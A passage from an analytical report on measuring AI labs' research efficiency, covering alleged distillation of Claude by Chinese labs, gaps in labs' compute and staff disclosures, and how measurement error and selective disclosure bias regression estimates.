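Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably can't close it. A student model much smaller than its teacher loses breadth, and leading labs can keep their best models private. Distillation also can't replace all reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build training environments and pay for trial and error. The fourfold gain in the worked example is consistent with this conclusion, but no study has measured the gain for a frontier lab.

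### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it bans the use of Claude's outputs to train competing models. It said that it had traced the accounts through network addresses, the metadata of requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek earlier that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

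None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. China's commerce ministry responded in September, after several US agencies issued an advisory on distillation. It called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

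By then Anthropic had extended its accusations to seven Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives much larger volumes than the February post:

| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
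| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Anthropic's accusation against it first became public in June.

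If the volumes are right, MiniMax's and Alibaba's are large enough to matter. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from 10 million exchanges, using the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. At the same length, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens. The 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek would come to only 1.5 billion, less than it used to distil R1.

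But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability the labs gained. Anthropic says that its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it doesn't give a number. It also has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that the controls have failed. Just Security likewise concludes that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent efficiency. That may well be true, but the published accusations don't include an estimate of how much of the efficiency would remain without distillation.

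US officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3. Several outside experts disputed the claim, pointing to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that Chinese companies now routinely distill American models, using their outputs to train smaller ones (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November 2026). The documents cover much of Chinese industry, though, so we can't tell from them how much the leading labs gain.

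#### What the exchanges were for

According to Anthropic's September report, Z.ai used Claude to grade answers, filter training data and write tasks, and Alibaba used it to help build its research infrastructure. Some of this is distillation, and some is the ordinary use of AI tools in research. A researcher comparing labs who counted every exchange as one of these would underestimate the effect of the other.

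Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It doesn't claim that this happened during benchmark tests. But a benchmark run through such a service could partly measure Claude, so testing the published weights directly is safer.

The report may also help explain the strong cybersecurity score of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai collected another American lab's solutions to hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade them. If so, cybersecurity is an especially poor benchmark for judging how efficiently Z.ai turns its own compute into capability.

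### Correcting for distillation

The simplest correction is to drop distilled models from the sample. This works for Minitron because Nvidia published how it distilled the models. But Anthropic notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, so dropping every distilled model would remove much of the sample. It would also bias the sample towards labs that hide distillation, by removing those that disclose it.

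A study that compares whole labs only has to account for distillation from another lab's model. When OpenAI distils GPT-5 into GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's total compute already includes the compute used to train GPT-5. A regression on individual models has to account for distillation within a lab as well.

Another option is to keep the student and add a share of the teacher's compute:

adjusted compute = student's compute + share × teacher's compute

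It is hard to choose what share of the teacher's training compute to add to the student's. If the teacher took ten times the student's compute and distillation helps as much as quadrupling the student's compute, the share is 0.3, since 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the teacher took 100 times as much and the benefit is the same, the share is 0.03. No single share fits both cases, and the compute used to train closed teachers is also a guess.

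Counting only the compute the teacher uses to generate its answers avoids the choice but makes almost no correction. Generating R1's 4 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train R1.

Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular tests and do worse in general. Held-out benchmarks, which use questions that labs have not seen or prepared for, would expose this. They would not help where the student model has really acquired the teacher's ability, because its score would be right but the compute counted for it would still be too low.

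All these corrections require knowing which labs distilled which models. Anthropic can count only the exchanges with Claude that it detects. The company says that SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, which would leave no direct link between SenseTime and Claude. A lab can also run an open-weight teacher model on its own chips, and nobody outside the lab would notice.

Some researchers instead look for signs of this training in the student model's writing, by comparing which words and phrases each model overuses. Epoch AI says the results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's data. Even a reliable match would identify the teacher model but not measure how much the student model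 gained.

Unless labs disclose more, a researcher can only calculate the result under different assumptions. If a follower appears four times as efficient as the leader, and distillation could have given it anything from no benefit to the equivalent of six times as much compute, the follower's own methods could be anywhere from four times as efficient as the leader's to a third less efficient.

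## What each lab discloses and how the gaps distort estimates

Outsiders can't easily detect distillation, and they also know little about labs' compute and staff. What they do know varies by lab, depending on where it is based, who funds it and whether it publishes its models.

| Lab | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power capacity at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025; spending from press reports | Tax return for 2016; press reports for recent years |
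| Anthropic | Total spending, from its prospectus | Headcount, from its prospectus |
| Google DeepMind | Estimates based on Google's total | Accounts of its British company |
| Meta | Estimates based on Meta's total | No separate count of AI staff on LinkedIn |
| MiniMax and Z.ai | Research and serving costs, from their prospectuses; model sizes | Staff costs, from their prospectuses |
| DeepSeek | Parameter and token counts for each model | A commercial database |

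For AI tool use, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published much, nearly all of it in 2026.

DeepMind has the longest record. British law requires its UK company to file accounts every year, and Whitfill and Wu took ten years of wage data from those accounts. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, so the British accounts now cover only part of the combined organisation.

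OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits have to publish their tax returns. According to Epoch AI, the return for 2016 lists 52 people. That number can exceed the headcount at any one time, because the form asks for everyone employed during the calendar year, including people who left before it ended. Whitfill and Wu could use OpenAI's filings for wage data only up to 2018. In 2019, OpenAI moved most of its work into a for-profit company.

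For later years, outsiders depend on leaks. In the most complete one in Epoch AI's database, OpenAI projected that in 2022 it would spend $416 million on "computing and data", $89 million on staff and $39 million on everything else. Staff would be 18% of spending on staff, compute and data, compared with 25% at MiniMax. But the $416 million includes the cost of serving users and buying data. If those made up a third of it, excluding them would raise the staff share to 24%.

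Open-weight labs such as DeepSeek publish enough for anyone to calculate the compute in a final training run, but usually not what they spend on experiments. OpenAI's total compute is fairly well known, but the size of its recent models isn't. MiniMax and Z.ai have, unusually, published both model weights and financial accounts, which let Denain and Wu compare final runs with total research compute at those two labs.

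### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and listed on the Nasdaq in November. OpenAI has not published one. It filed confidentially in June and now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

Anthropic's filing is the best source on any leading American lab, but it was written for investors and omits much of the data needed for a regression. It gives total spending on compute and infrastructure, which rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills among these costs, so the total doesn't measure spending on chips alone. Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't explain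 how it divides compute between training, research and customers. The company also names the four kinds of chips it uses, but doesn't give their shares or its total power capacity.

Anthropic gives two headcounts, 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, and a third can be estimated from its revenue per employee. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports from a later version of the filing that revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the last 12 months and $1.4 million the year before. Revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Dividing that by $6.6 million gives 5,300, so Anthropic evidently used the headcount at the end of the period. The same calculation for the previous year gives about 1,900 employees in September 2025.

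Anthropic's staff grew about 2.6-fold a year up to September 2025 and about 2.8-fold a year after that. Growth this steady doesn't help a regression separate the effect of staff from that of compute.

Readers can also check press reports against the prospectus. The reports' projection of 2025 revenue was within 2% of the actual figure, but Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's costs, based on the same projections, was about $3 billion, or 23%, too low. Different definitions of loss may explain part of the difference. The projected loss was EBITDA, according to Epoch AI, and so excludes depreciation, while the operating loss in the filing includes it. Anyone who used the press-based estimate for 2025 and the filing for 2026 would overstate the year's growth in costs by 0.27 log units, nearly twice the difference between Anthropic's compute growth and the average for the two leading labs.

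### How few records there are

Epoch AI's database of AI companies is the largest public collection of figures on AI labs' staff and compute spending. In November 2026 it covered 11 companies, with 51 staff counts and 14 records of compute spending. A panel of 11 companies over four years would need 44 compute figures, so the 14 records could fill at most a third of it. Epoch AI leaves four of the 14 out of its chart, which it usually does when a figure isn't comparable with the others.

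Coverage of compute spending, which matters most here, is growing slowly. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's database as of September 2025, when it had 30 revenue reports, 40 staff counts and 11 records of compute spending. Over the next 14 months, Epoch AI added 44 revenue reports but only three compute records. Journalists and investors ask about revenue much more often than about research budgets.

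Epoch AI's separate data on chip use help to fill the gap. They cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which gives 15 observations. A regression with five lab effects, two year effects (the third year is the baseline) and three inputs would have to estimate ten coefficients from them. Even 15 observations is optimistic, because in May 2026 Epoch AI's Josh You wrote that he didn't know enough about DeepMind's or Meta's compute to measure its growth. Without those two labs, the regression would have nine observations for eight coefficients.

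### Figures that measure different things

You et al. sort staff counts into four types: the whole company, its main AI division, a single division or role, and contractors. The important question for a panel is whether the share of researchers in a lab's count changes over time. This share seems to have changed little at Anthropic. In Zeki Data's figures, research and engineering staff grew 2.5-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.7-fold growth of the whole company.

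OpenAI's headcount is much less certain. Press reports and market-research firms agreed until the end of 2023, but since then the press figures have been about half as large. The market-research firms don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell why. Epoch AI's counts, which rely on the press, imply that OpenAI's staff grows about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at Anthropic. If the twofold gap opened over two years, the yearly growth factor in the market-research figures would be 1.4 times as large, or about 2.4. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in staff growth would then shrink from 0.57 log units a year to 0.22.

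Compute comparisons also depend on whether compute is measured by power or spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's 1.9. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. The gap is 0.3 log units by power and about 0.9 by spending. Some of the difference between the two measures is due to timing, since a bill covers the whole year and Anthropic may have added most of its capacity near the end. Anthropic's power figure also comes from a competitor.

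#### Labs inside larger companies

Estimating DeepMind's compute requires deciding which of Google's chips to count. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI counts the chips in that half that run Gemini for business customers as DeepMind's, but excludes the chips in the other half that run search, advertising and YouTube recommendations. Its median estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Its interval for OpenAI, which disclosed its power capacity, is narrower, at 1.25 to 2.19 million.

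Meta is similar, but its allocation has also been changing. Third parties thought frontier AI and recommendation systems each had about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Later that year, Mark Zuckerberg promised his new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share probably rose.

#### Rented data centres

In 2026, xAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. The data centre holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025. At that time, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as xAI. Counting Colossus 1 towards Anthropic's total instead of xAI's raises the ratio to 4.7. A researcher who counted chips by owner would credit xAI with compute that trains Claude.

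Spending is also a flawed proxy for compute, because labs may pay different prices for the same capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, almost as much as the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on its whole fleet in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. If so, a regression that uses spending to measure compute would count the premium as extra compute.

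### How random errors shrink an estimate

Suppose that all these errors are random, so that outsiders overestimate compute as often as they underestimate it. The estimated effect of compute will still be too small. Errors spread the labs out along the compute axis without changing their capability, which makes the line through them flatter. Statisticians call this attenuation. If S is the variance of the true differences in compute growth, E is the variance of the errors and b is the true effect, a regression with plenty of data finds

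b × S / (S + E)

The uncertainty about DeepMind gives an idea of the size of E. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so a range from 1 to 2.5 million implies a standard deviation of ln(2.5) / 3.29, or 0.28, and a variance of 0.078. For S, take the deviations of 0.14 from the worked example of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their variance is 0.021. As an illustration, imagine a large panel in which labs' growth rates differ by this much and every lab's compute growth is as uncertain as DeepMind's level of compute. The regression would find

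b × 0.021 / (0.021 + 0.078) = 0.21 × b

or about a fifth of the true effect. If one log unit of compute really added 6.5 ECI points, it would appear to add 1.4.

This treats an error in DeepMind's level of compute as if it were an error in its growth. The two errors are typically the same size only if the errors in the level at the start and end of the period have a correlation of 0.5. If Epoch AI overestimates DeepMind's compute by 30% every year, the growth rate is right and the lab effect absorbs the error. If each year's error is independent, the growth rate contains the errors from both the start and end years. The table shows what fraction of the true effect the regression would recover.

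| Correlation between the two errors | Growth over one year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Comparing labs over three years helps a lot because the true differences between them accumulate and the errors don't. The errors in the estimates for DeepMind may well be highly correlated from year to year, since most of the uncertainty is about its share of Google's chips, and that share may change slowly. The correlation is probably lower for Meta.

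The formula also assumes that each estimate is the true value plus random error. Some are better described as cautious guesses, with the true values scattered around them. For example, analysts who know nothing about a lab may assign it the industry average, so their guesses vary less across labs than the true values do. Errors of this kind make a regression less precise but don't bias its slope toward zero. Epoch AI's medians mix direct evidence with guesses, so the real attenuation is probably milder than the table suggests.

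#### When another input takes the credit

When a regression includes several inputs, measurement error in one also distorts the estimates for the others. Suppose compute and staff each add 5 points per log unit, their growth rates vary equally across labs, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Staff numbers are exact, but compute has the error variance of 0.078. The regression would then estimate 0.8 points for compute and 7.1 for staff. Labs that add compute quickly also tend to hire quickly, so staff growth partly tracks compute growth, with less measurement error, and the regression attributes part of compute's effect to staff.

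The input with the best data will tend to look the most important. AI tool use has the worst data of the three inputs, so its effect is the easiest to miss.

#### Corrections

If S and E are known, a researcher can divide the estimate by the fraction in the table. At 21%, this multiplies the estimate by almost five, but it does the same to the standard error.

A better method uses two separate measurements of the same thing. If x₁ and x₂ are two estimates of log compute with unrelated errors and y is capability, then

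b = covariance of y and x₂ / covariance of x₁ and x₂

Errors in x₁ and x₂ don't affect the result on average if the error in each estimate is unrelated to the other estimate. This condition fails if both estimates rest on the same leak or the same assumed mix of chips. The approach looks feasible for OpenAI, where Epoch AI gets broadly similar totals from power capacity and from spending divided by the price of chip time. For Anthropic, the power and spending estimates disagree, and for DeepMind there is no separate spending figure.

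### Errors that differ by type of lab

Random errors make a regression less precise, but more data would reduce that loss, and the formula gives the direction of the bias they cause. Errors that differ systematically between kinds of labs are worse because they can bias the estimate in either direction.

If a group of closed labs has ten times the compute of a group of open-weight labs, and the true effect is 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute, the closed labs' models should be 15 points ahead. Outsiders can calculate the open-weight labs' compute accurately from parameter and token counts, but they have to guess the closed labs'. If they guess twice the true figure, the estimated effect falls to 5.0. If they guess half, it rises to 9.3. Adding more labs to either group would not correct the error.

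Outside estimates of a lab's compute could plausibly be too high or too low. The outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute may be several times too high. Epoch AI's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to serve those labs' models to their own cloud customers, which would add roughly 25% to each lab's total. DeepMind's total already includes this serving because Google is both the lab and the cloud company. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 10% on Epoch AI's medians, but rises to 38% if those Microsoft chips are included.

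Compute estimates can also be circular. An analyst who has no compute data for a closed model may infer from its capability that it took a lot of compute to train. A regression that uses such estimates will show a close relationship between compute and capability, partly because the analyst assumed one.

Lab effects remove such errors only if the errors stay constant over time, and changes in disclosure make them jump. DeepMind's accounts stopped matching the lab after the merger, OpenAI's nonprofit filings became less useful after 2018, and the source for Anthropic's figures changed from press reports to a prospectus in 2026. In a regression, such a jump looks the same as a real change in inputs.

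### Why labs stay silent

Labs have reasons for what they publish, so missing data can bias estimates as well as make them less precise. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, includes impressive figures on AI use, such as Claude writing 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Mint reads these figures as part of the company's pitch to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers self-improving AI the core of the filing's business plan. A lab whose tools had helped less would have had little reason to publish comparable numbers.

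In a simple example of how much nondisclosure can distort estimates, half the labs have ten times the compute of the others. The true effect of compute is 6.5 points per natural-log unit, so the average gap between the two groups is 15 points. Luck raises or lowers the score of each lab's best model by 5 points. Relative to the low-compute average, the low-compute labs score −5 or +5 and the high-compute labs score 10 or 20.

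| Labs in the data | Average gap | Estimated effect per log unit |
|---|---|---|
| All labs | 15 | 6.5 |
| Without unlucky small labs | 10 | 4.3 |
| Without unlucky large labs | 20 | 8.7 |

Small labs with weak models are easy to miss. You et al. explain that Epoch AI has no formal criteria for including companies and gave priority to those near the frontier or with large businesses. A small lab gets in by doing unusually well for its compute, which makes compute look less useful than it is. MiniMax and Z.ai are examples, since they were successful enough to sell shares to the public.

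Large labs with disappointing results are harder to overlook than small ones, but they can withhold how much compute they used. A lab has good reason to do so if it used a huge amount on a disappointing model, and good reason to publish the figure if it got a strong model with little compute. If only the high-compute failures are missing, estimates will overstate how useful compute is. Besiroglu and colleagues suspected something similar in their sample of computer vision papers. For AI labs, nobody knows which kind of missing data is more common, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

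Figures that a lab must publish by law are safer to use, because the lab can't wait for a good year to release them. DeepMind's accounts are in this category. Prospectuses are only partly so, because a company must disclose its costs when it goes public but can choose when to go public.

### What labs could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that labs could measure and, in their view, feasibly share. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs, how labs divide research spending between inputs, and how much AI models contribute to research. They also want the training compute of models released after 2024.

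| Data | Problem it would reduce | Problem that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of recent models | Guesses about closed models, and the attenuation they cause | Compute inherited from another lab's model |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Mistaking better methods for more compute | Methods copied from other labs |
| Research spending on staff, data, experiments and AI labour | Support staff and customer compute in the totals; the fixed ratio of research to training compute | Shortages, which make spending a poor guide to value |
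| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Reliance on code counts and token spending | Labs judging their own models |

Algorithmic efficiency may be the easiest to measure inside a lab. Cunningham and colleagues mention one simple measure, the amount of training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error. This amount fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. A lab could repeat such a test every quarter with its own methods, and outsiders would no longer have to infer its progress from benchmark scores and guesses about compute. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the measure ignores later capabilities and gains that depend on scale, so a lab would have to run the test at several scales.

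The spending shares would help most with the inputs. They would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption about research compute and give elasticities directly at any lab without serious shortages. For a panel, labs would also have to use the same definitions and dates, and report actual amounts or growth rates as well as shares, because a lab that doubled its spending on everything would report the same shares.

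Measuring AI's contribution would require an agreed way to count advances, and Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of method matters. Anthropic first reported that its average engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, then reported 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. A lab could also publish a list of its main advances and who or what found each one, but that would be close to the "roadmap" that Anthropic did not want METR to reveal.

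None of these four items would show how much labs learn from each other's models, but the companies that sell those models have some of the data. Anthropic estimates, according to Mint, that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including labs that trained on Claude's answers. That is $1.7 to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so it is only an upper limit on what Anthropic thinks rival labs paid for distillation. A breakdown by type of violation and by customer would let researchers attribute the benefit of Claude's outputs to the right labs in the right quarters.
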